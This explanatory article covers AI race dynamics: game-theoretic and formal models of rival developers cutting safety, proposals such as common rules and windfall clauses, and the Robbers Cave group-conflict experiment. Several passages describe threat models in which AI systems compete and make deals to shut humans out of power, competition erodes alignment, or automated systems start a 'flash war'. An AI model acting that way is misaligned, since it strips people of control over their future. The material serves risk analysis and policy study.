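# Rivalry and cooperation between human and AI groups, and the risk of catastrophe

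## What the dispute is about

Researchers in AI safety study rivalry between groups as one cause of catastrophe. They worry that competing parties may build or use powerful artificial intelligence less carefully than any of them would without competitors. They disagree about how large this danger is and whether avoiding it requires the rivals to cooperate. Some think instead that the most dangerous world would be one in which a single party had no rivals left.

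In this debate, groups are rivals when one group's gain is another's loss, or when they believe it is. A race is a contest in which finishing first brings an advantage and taking care slows a competitor down. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a great-power war, or of humanity losing control of its future.

The dispute concerns five kinds of rivalry. Among states, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, places the United States and China firmly in the lead in AI but expects more countries to join the contest if current trends continue. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers and to build the most capable system. Political camps compete over policy. In the United States, one camp includes Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,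 2026). Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, answer that restraint would let competitors gain ground. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can compete with one another. Finally, humans and AI systems may come to oppose each other as two groups.

### Three claims

Many writers hold that rivalry makes catastrophe more likely. In its strongest form, the claim applies even when everyone involved is well-meaning and well informed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If the gamble would avert defeat, it makes sense to any leader who thinks losing control would be less than about ten times as bad as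 losing the war. Leaders on the other side can reason the same way, and the world then faces the risk that either side loses control. The figures are invented for illustration, but the paper concludes from the pattern that if an existential catastrophe happens, meaning extinction or a ruin from which humanity could not recover, the likeliest reason will be that rivals failed to agree to end their AI races.

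This leads to the claim that safety requires cooperation. The best argument for it is that one party's restraint does not protect even that party. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, appeal to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one determines the outcome for all. Even good intentions on every side would not be enough. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a case in which Group A runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability, and Group B publishes an algorithm from which that system acquires it. Neither group built the dangerous system that results, and neither could have prevented it without knowing what the other was doing. An essayist for Imagining the Digital Future (2026)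 makes the most demanding version of the claim, that survival, if it is possible, probably requires international cooperation on restricting AI that can outthink people. "Cooperation" here ranges from sharing safety research to a worldwide halt, and an argument for one form does not by itself justify another.

The other side claims that several rivals who check one another are safer than one unchallenged power. A world is unipolar if one AI system, or one owner of such systems, dominates it, and multipolar if several of comparable power share it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats these as the ends of a scale, with a handful of national AI projects somewhere in between.

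The case for a multipolar outcome, with many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, rests mostly on being able to correct mistakes. Whoever builds a single dominant system has to align it, that is, give it goals compatible with human interests, at the first attempt. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that people have solved almost no problem at the first attempt. With many systems, developers can learn from a bad one and build a better one next, and if attack is no easier than defence, a well-behaved majority can contain a rogue system and shut it down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a single system would have absolute power over humanity, which would tempt people to abuse it. But it also calls the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma", because nobody can predict well how multiple systems would interact.

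Having many AI systems instead of one does not by itself protect people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that many AI systems, competing and making deals with each other, could shut humans out of power as thoroughly as a single system could. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* concedes that competition might weaken the good behaviour of systems that were well aligned at first. Some writers describe this worry in terms of natural selection among AI systems.

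Much of the disagreement depends on how fast a lead grows. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that a leading system that improves itself can pull away only if its abilities double in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If training a successor takes three to six months, which the essay described as common in January 2026, the leader gets one or two generations ahead before the rival starts improving at the same rate. If a doubling takes days, a six-month lead is decisive. The doubling time also determines how desperate the race is, since a company that expects to lose only some market share by coming second has little reason to gamble with safety to come first. Rivalry can therefore be dangerous because groups compete for dominance, even though having several rivals is protective as long as none of them achieves it.

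### How parties who prefer safety end up without it

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects are questioned separately and each does better by informing on the other. Here, two companies each choose whether to test a new system carefully or rush it out. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and company A's result comes first.

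| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A does better by hurrying either way, and the same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2. If both had taken care, each would have got 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem without numbers. One company cuts its safety testing, the others match the cut to keep their positions, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same positions as before.

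A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Here, both companies hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, because a company that slowed down by itself would drop from 2 points to 1. Appeals to conscience therefore do little in such a game, but a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, can change what the companies choose. Suppose a regulator takes two points from any company that hurries. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it still earns 3 against a careful rival and 1 against a hasty one, while hurrying now earns 2 and 0.

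AI development may not have these payoffs. Suppose a company that hurries past a careful rival stands a good chance of losing control of what it builds, so that its payoff is 2 rather than 4. Each company then does best to take care if it expects its rival to take care, and to hurry if it expects its rival to hurry. Mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria, and the obstacle to mutual care is distrust rather than temptation. Several opponents of racing seem to have a similar situation in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is in nobody's self-interest. If they are right, rivals mainly need ways to see what the others are doing, whereas under the original payoffs they also need penalties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that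 competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and customers' demand for reliable products can also change the payoffs.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. An externality is a harm that one party's choice causes to others, and that the party therefore gives too little weight. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives an example from farming. A producer who gave up a cheap, harmful pesticide would lose sales to one who kept using it, and the people it harms have no say in either decision. A reckless AI developer imposes an externality on the whole world.

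Rivalry can arise without greed. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, as when a state builds a missile shield and its rival fears that it can no longer deter an attack. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defense and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition rather well, because the same model can find software flaws to fix or to exploit.

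### Four routes from rivalry to disaster

The table describes a route in which rivals take less care. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time available for work on alignment and to draw money and people away from it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from industry. Under pressure from imports, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and the car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried out an airliner to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both cases show competition reducing care, but the harm was far smaller than an existential disaster. AI Impacts knows of no case in which such pressures produced a disaster of that kind, and adds that AI might ease the pressures as well as worsen them. More closely related evidence comes from a formal model of rival teams, experiments with people in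 competing groups, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026.

War is the oldest of the routes, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could lead to it. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may believe that it would win. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may prefer to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which one automated system mistakes a fault for an attack and retaliates, setting off the other side's systems before any human can step in. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as science fiction, and they would hesitate to strike a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The main test cases are the Cold War arms races and present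 relations between Washington and Beijing. A bargaining analysis extends the question to war between humans and AI systems, where each side might want to strike first even though both would rather cooperate.

Rivalry can also destroy the ability to agree. It encourages secrecy, which keeps facts out of public debate, and it makes joint research on safety harder to arrange. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, blamed race dynamics for increased lobbying for deregulation. Losing the ability to agree harms nobody directly, but it removes the means of stopping the other kinds of harm. The loss is also hard to measure, and these authors offer mostly argument rather than data. Political camps in the AI debate are the closest thing to a direct test, and the dealings between the American and Chinese governments and among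 the companies are also relevant.

In the remaining route, rivals may hand control to machines without any accident or attack, because whoever declines to do so falls behind. A general whose opponent decides at machine speed has reason to delegate, and so does a company whose competitors have replaced their managers with AI. Critch and Krueger describe a commercial version in which companies that run without people come to trade mostly with one another. Eventually humans have nothing to offer that these companies need, and so have no influence over what the companies do. Each step toward this outcome can look sensible to whoever takes it. Simulations with groups of AI agents, the analysis of war between humans and AI, and the proposal for many balanced AI systems are all relevant to how such a world would behave.

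### What would replace the rivalry

Whether rivalry raises risk depends on what it is compared with. Two rival companies that rush may well be less safe than the same two under a common rule, but still safer than one company that is accountable to nobody.

A common rule leaves the rivals in place but limits what they may do. Such a rule can be weak. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord signed by leaders of competing American companies on September 29, 2026 is voluntary, though the president called it "morally binding". The rule also need not come from a government. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it. Rendall and colleagues see verification as the difficulty for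 an international rule, and in the long run also better algorithms, which would let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

A merger ends the rivalry by putting both companies under a single owner. In the table above, that owner would choose mutual care, because it has the highest total, 6 against 5 or 4. Some writers have proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the American plans of 1946 for atomic energy. But a single owner could still neglect harm to outsiders, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of putting everything in one organisation: a single point of failure, values fixed permanently by whoever is in charge, and an internal struggle for power that favours the ruthless.

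Domination would end the rivalry by leaving only one party. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a similar objection about China's response to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. It argues that such a plan relies on rivals accepting lasting inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without acting to stop it. The paper instead proposes that several powers deter one another, which keeps the rivalry but tries to make it stable.

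## A model of rival teams racing to build the first AI

In the two-company table above, each company either takes care or hurries. Real developers can give up a little safety or a lot, and there are more than two of them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) treated safety as a matter of degree, which let them calculate how the danger changes with the number of rivals, the hostility between them and what they know about one another. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford released the model as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Economists and political scientists have since extended the model or built others that give different answers.

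### The rules of the race

In this model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

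The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how bad a team finds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

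The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, their capabilities are nearly the same and the less careful team usually wins.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

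All the teams are then in the same position, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. The team's expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so winning is worth es more. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

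The cut also makes the team's AI more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster if the team wins. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the expected loss from this added risk is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If the teams were all above or all below the safety level the formula gives, each would gain by moving slightly toward it. When the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

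The derivation also shows why extra rivals are dangerous in this model. A team gains the same amount from skimping on safety however many rivals it has, but the expected harm to itself shrinks as their number grows. This is because a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability c chooses a safety of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, so carelessness would mostly endanger their own success. A weak team has little to lose by being careless because it is unlikely to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people who played a simulated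 race.

The race is never safer with private information than with no information. With private information, the strongest possible team, with capability μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1), and weaker teams choose lower levels. Since e is at most 1, even the strongest team's level is no higher than the μ/(en) that every team chooses with no information.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team still wins, but its safety depends on Δ, its capability lead over the second-place team. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore gains from overtaking only if es is greater than Δ, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, the highest level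 that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

### A worked example

Setting μ at 1 makes skill and risk-taking about equally important. The risk of disaster is then:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
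| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The top row is easy to check. Two uninformed teams at full enmity choose a safety level of s = 1/2. With private information, the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3 and chooses a safety level of half its capability, so its average safety is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability, which also averages 1/3. The risk is therefore 2/3 with either private or public information.

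Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. For two uninformed teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk to zero. If each team knows its own capability, the risk falls only from 67 to 56 percent. For the uninformed teams, 0.5 is exactly the boundary where complete safety becomes worthwhile, so the risk returns to 17 percent if enmity rises to 0.6, and to 33 percent if a third team joins at 0.5.

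Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column of the table. Extra teams can lower the risk when information is private and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8. At μ = 5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks when information is private, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If capabilities are public, adding three teams at μ = 5 raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because the top two teams are more often close together. The benefit under private information is modest, since the risk is already down to about 5 percent when extra teams begin to help. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

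The model cannot show whether having several rivals protects against a single unchallenged power, because its assumptions make a monopoly perfectly safe. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since precautions only slow it down and it has nobody to outrun. The model leaves out the possibility that a monopoly could abuse its position, fail for lack of knowledge, or make a mistake that needs a competitor to correct it.

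### Does knowing a rival's strength help?

The model is best known for the claim, in Armstrong and colleagues' abstract, that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only part of this claim. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information, but public information can be safer than private, as it is in the table at an enmity of 0.5. At full enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when skill matters more. With two teams at μ = 4, the risk is 8 percent if capabilities are private and 23 percent if they are public. This is because a private race is dangerous only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, while a public race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes unlikely much more slowly.

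All of this assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a higher score only improves a state's odds. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

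where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the results approach those of the 2013 model.

Greater decisiveness makes the race more dangerous under most conditions, because giving up a little safety then improves a team's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find that they are far apart, but if they are nearly level, each has reason to cut safety sharply. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

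Luck has the most effect on rivals who know they are equally capable. Without luck, the slightest cut in safety decides the race between them, but when luck plays a large part, the same cut barely changes the odds, so both can be more careful. States that do not know how strong their rival is respond less to luck, because they are already uncertain whether a cut would decide the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the 2013 warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

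Even then, openness can do very little harm. For the plotted values of μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe a race without luck, give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether information is private or public. Openness does a lot of harm only when skill matters more. At μ = 3 and the same enmity, the risk is 13 percent with private information and 27 percent with public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, when the United States was close behind, and Washington hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival started a race in response. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen as illustrations. The Sputnik case mainly shows extra speed and reveals little about how much safety anyone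 gave up for it. The researchers also infer decisiveness from how confident officials and scientists sounded, because nobody can measure it directly.

If this reading is right, the effect of teams revealing their capabilities changes during a race. Early on, when nobody knows which approach will work and luck matters a lot, openness tends to ease the rivalry. Near the end, when more effort reliably brings success, it can intensify a close race.

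Neither model includes the effect of a team learning how dangerous its own work is. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a lab may become much more careful once its leaders believe that their current work poses an existential risk. Teams in the 2013 model always know exactly how dangerous a given level of precaution is, and learn only about their position in the race. Real developers are uncertain about both the danger and their position, so learning more about their own systems could make them safer even if learning about their rivals did not.

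### The other assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything, apart from whatever satisfaction the losers take in a rival's success. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, changed this. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because part of the prize goes to something the loser values, and the effect on the race is the same as that of lower enmity. If the developers pledge a share τ, and d is how bad they find the donation on the same scale as e, the effective enmity is

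e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If two uninformed teams, with e and μ both at 1, pledge half the prize to causes for which d is 0.4, the effective enmity drops to 0.625 and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 20 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, so both gain by signing even though the winner has to give half the prize away. But the pledge is hard to enforce, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings.

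*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies deploy too early when the first mover gains a large advantage, but may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiment without bearing the risk themselves.

The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, which ignores customers' demand for reliable products. The assumption holds if s stands only for precautions that do nothing for performance. The race then puts pressure on a smaller part of safety work, though possibly the part that matters most for preventing a catastrophe. The size of the slowdown matters just as much. For two uninformed teams at full enmity, the risk is 95 percent at μ = 0.1 and zero at μ = 2, and Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate μ. Their model can therefore show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

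In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. If both states' care counts equally toward safety, the risk for two uninformed rivals at full enmity and μ = 1 rises from 50 to 75 percent in the version without luck. The risk rises because a state that wins now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, and at full enmity it does not care what happens if it loses.

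Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, with a small reward for each round and a large prize at the end. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything they have earned. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns most.

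In a short race, the final prize matters most. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safe conduct prevails only when the chance of losing everything is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. Below 33 percent, unsafe conduct leaves them better off on average. In a long race, the rewards along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe or reciprocating developers prevail if the risk of a setback is high enough. These averages include only the developers' own earnings, so they don't show whether unsafe conduct would be good for anyone outside the race.

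Rival teams may both pause if they can adjust their speed continuously. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to the maximum. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced system passes a safety threshold, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. Companies that are level with each other both pause if they are not too far past the threshold, but race if they are well past it. One likely reason is that Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger rises more and more slowly beyond the threshold, so another step adds little danger when the companies are already far past it.

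Secrecy is harmful here. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan calibrates a model of competing AI companies and summarizes Fudenberg and Koh as finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies that would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in the version of the two-company game where distrust was the obstacle. If they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for the other to give up. The 2013 result that ignorance is safest depends on teams having no agreement to monitor. When safety depends on mutual restraint, teams need to see what their rivals are doing.

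### Ord's objection

In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race to the bottom on safety, because they all have better options than an equilibrium with very little safety. According to an AI-generated abstract of the paper, his model makes few assumptions. A lab that cuts safety to get ahead may end up with a disaster, or with the other lab in control anyway. The labs could instead draw lots to decide who drops out of the race, or enforce an agreement on one part of their work, such as publishing their safety research.

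In the 2013 model, rivals could do much better by drawing lots than by racing. Two uninformed teams at full enmity, with μ at 1, each have an expected payoff of 0.25, because each has a one-half chance of winning and the winner's AI works half the time. If they tossed a coin instead and the winner went ahead alone with complete safety, each would expect 0.5. With five teams, drawing lots would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.2. The teams would gain even without goodwill, since in this example each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

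Teams do not always have an incentive to cut safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* compares the proportional fall in the chance of a friendly AI with the proportional rise in the chance of winning. In the 2013 model, a cut benefits a team only if the first figure divided by the second is less than the enmity, e. If a cut makes a friendly AI 10 percent less likely and winning 15 percent more likely, the ratio is 0.67, so the cut benefits the team at full enmity but not at an enmity of 0.5. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, similarly disputes the argument that "they" will build dangerous AI if "we" do not, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

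These arguments show that the rivals have reason to look for an agreement, but keeping one is harder. In the coin-toss example, the loser gets nothing by staying out and could expect to gain something by quietly starting again. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer the bargain but it fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. An agreement to publish safety research is easier to keep, because everyone can see whether a lab is publishing, but it doesn't stop the race.

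A high risk of disaster may not deter the rivals either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational developers deploy AI even though they expect the risk to leave them worse off overall. Raising the risk makes this region larger, because a developer who holds back still suffers any catastrophe a rival causes and also gives up its chance of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful, since a high risk rules out perpetual racing. Their companies can keep adjusting their speed to each other, so holding back can be part of a joint pause. The likelihood of Ord's better options therefore depends less on how much the rivals fear disaster than on whether one side's restraint leads the other to hold back too.

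### Splitting an industry into more firms

The 2013 model suggests that fewer teams are usually safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, agrees that a single developer would be safer than several, but finds that two rivals are the most dangerous number and that adding more makes every developer more careful.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning. But if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, all the players are ruined. In one numerical example, catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, both compared with losing the contest and surviving. When strength gives a moderate advantage, the best equilibrium has a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe with two players and 4.5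 percent with five. When the advantage is ten times as sensitive to strength, the risks are 42 and 32 percent. There is also always an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible.

Polborn reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors because he makes a different assumption about who can cause the disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so each team worries less about it in a crowded race. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player can ruin everyone, including itself, no matter who would have won. Adding players therefore hardly reduces the expected harm to a player from loosening its restrictions further, but it makes a small loosening less likely to put that player ahead of all the others. The level of care also depends entirely on the player who most wants to win. The others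 loosen their restrictions to match, because being more careful than the most reckless player does nothing to reduce the risk.

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. In Polborn's earlier model, players give up nothing directly by showing restraint, and a new player does not take resources from the others. Whether extra competitors add danger therefore depends partly on whether they bring new resources or divide the existing ones.

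Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while building the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

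The same threshold complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the threshold. When there are only a few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because the firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Anyone who follows this advice still has to weigh the dangers of concentrated power, which are separate from the trade-off between speed and safety.

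The paper also suggests that one firm can improve matters without waiting for a rule. If it convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A public AI project designed to put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, by contrast, a leader that took more care than its lead allowed would be overtaken.

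## Experiments with people in rival groups and in a simulated AI race

In the formal models, rival teams calculate their best choice and the hostility between them never changes. Experiments can show how such hostility arises and whether people in a contest behave as the models predict. None of these experiments involved anything close to a catastrophe. The best known took place at a summer camp, and the most recent was an online game with a £2 prize.

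### The Robbers Cave camp

In June 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team brought 22 boys, about eleven years old, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) explain in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that they chose similar boys who had never met. All were healthy, did well at school and came from settled middle-class families in the same city. Old quarrels or differences of class or religion therefore could not explain any hostility that developed between them.

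The boys arrived in two groups, a day apart, and the staff kept them separate for about a week. Each group had tasks that needed everyone's help, such as cooking a meal from bulk ingredients. The groups developed leaders and customs, and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Rivalry began before the staff had arranged any contest. When the Rattlers heard other boys playing on the ball field, which they considered their own, they wanted to "run them off" and challenge them.

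The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other events. The winners would get a trophy, medals and a knife for every boy, and the losers would get nothing. On the first day of contests, the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. That evening, after losing the tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the Rattlers seized and burned the Eagles' flag. Fist fights, insults and raids followed.

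By the end of this stage, neither group wanted anything to do with the other, while cooperation within each group was at its strongest. Sherif and colleagues conclude that good relations within groups do not carry over to relations between them. If that is true more generally, a company whose employees trust one another could still be a ruthless competitor.

The researchers first tried to reconcile the boys by bringing the groups together seven times for things they all enjoyed, such as meals, films and firecrackers. The boys stayed hostile, and at one lunch the groups pelted each other with rolls and mashed potatoes.

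The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* defines a superordinate goal as one that both groups badly want but can reach only by working together. The staff secretly shut off the camp's water and stuffed sacking into the tap of the storage tank, and thirsty boys from both groups took turns trying to clear it. The groups also pooled money to see *Treasure Island*. On a camping trip, the driver assigned to fetch lunch pretended his truck would not start, and the boys pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war.

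One shared task did not end the hostility between the groups. The boys threw food again at supper on the day they restored the water, and stopped only after the cook told them that cleaning up left her less time to make good meals. Over the next few days the groups began taking turns to enter the dining hall first, and later to choose songs. On the way home the Rattlers spent a five-dollar prize on malted milks for all twenty remaining boys.

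The staff asked the boys whom they liked and disliked, once at the height of the conflict and again after the shared tasks. The last column below shows the percentages expected if each boy had picked at random from the other nineteen.

| Choices that went to the other group | During the conflict | After the shared tasks | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friends | 6.4% | 36.4% | 47% |
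| Eagles' friends | 7.5% | 23.2% | 58% |
| Rattlers' dislikes | 75% | 15% | 47% |
| Eagles' dislikes | 95% | 47.1% | 58% |

By the end, neither group singled out the other for dislike, although members of both still had most of their friends in their own group. Cooperation had therefore removed most of the hostility, while the groups remained distinct.

It is less certain that the shared tasks caused the change, because there was no comparison camp where the tournament ended and the boys just had time to calm down. The failure of the earlier meetings is some evidence that time alone was not the cause, but those meetings covered only a few days.

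### What the adults did

Sherif and his team intervened repeatedly in the experiment. They acknowledge that they included events such as cabin inspections so that they could adjust the scores and keep both groups hopeful. They also made sure that the Eagles won, because two Eagles had already gone home and the staff feared that a defeat would break up the group before the reconciliation stage. After the flag burning, the staff sent the Rattlers to the field first so that they would discover the damage before the Eagles arrived.

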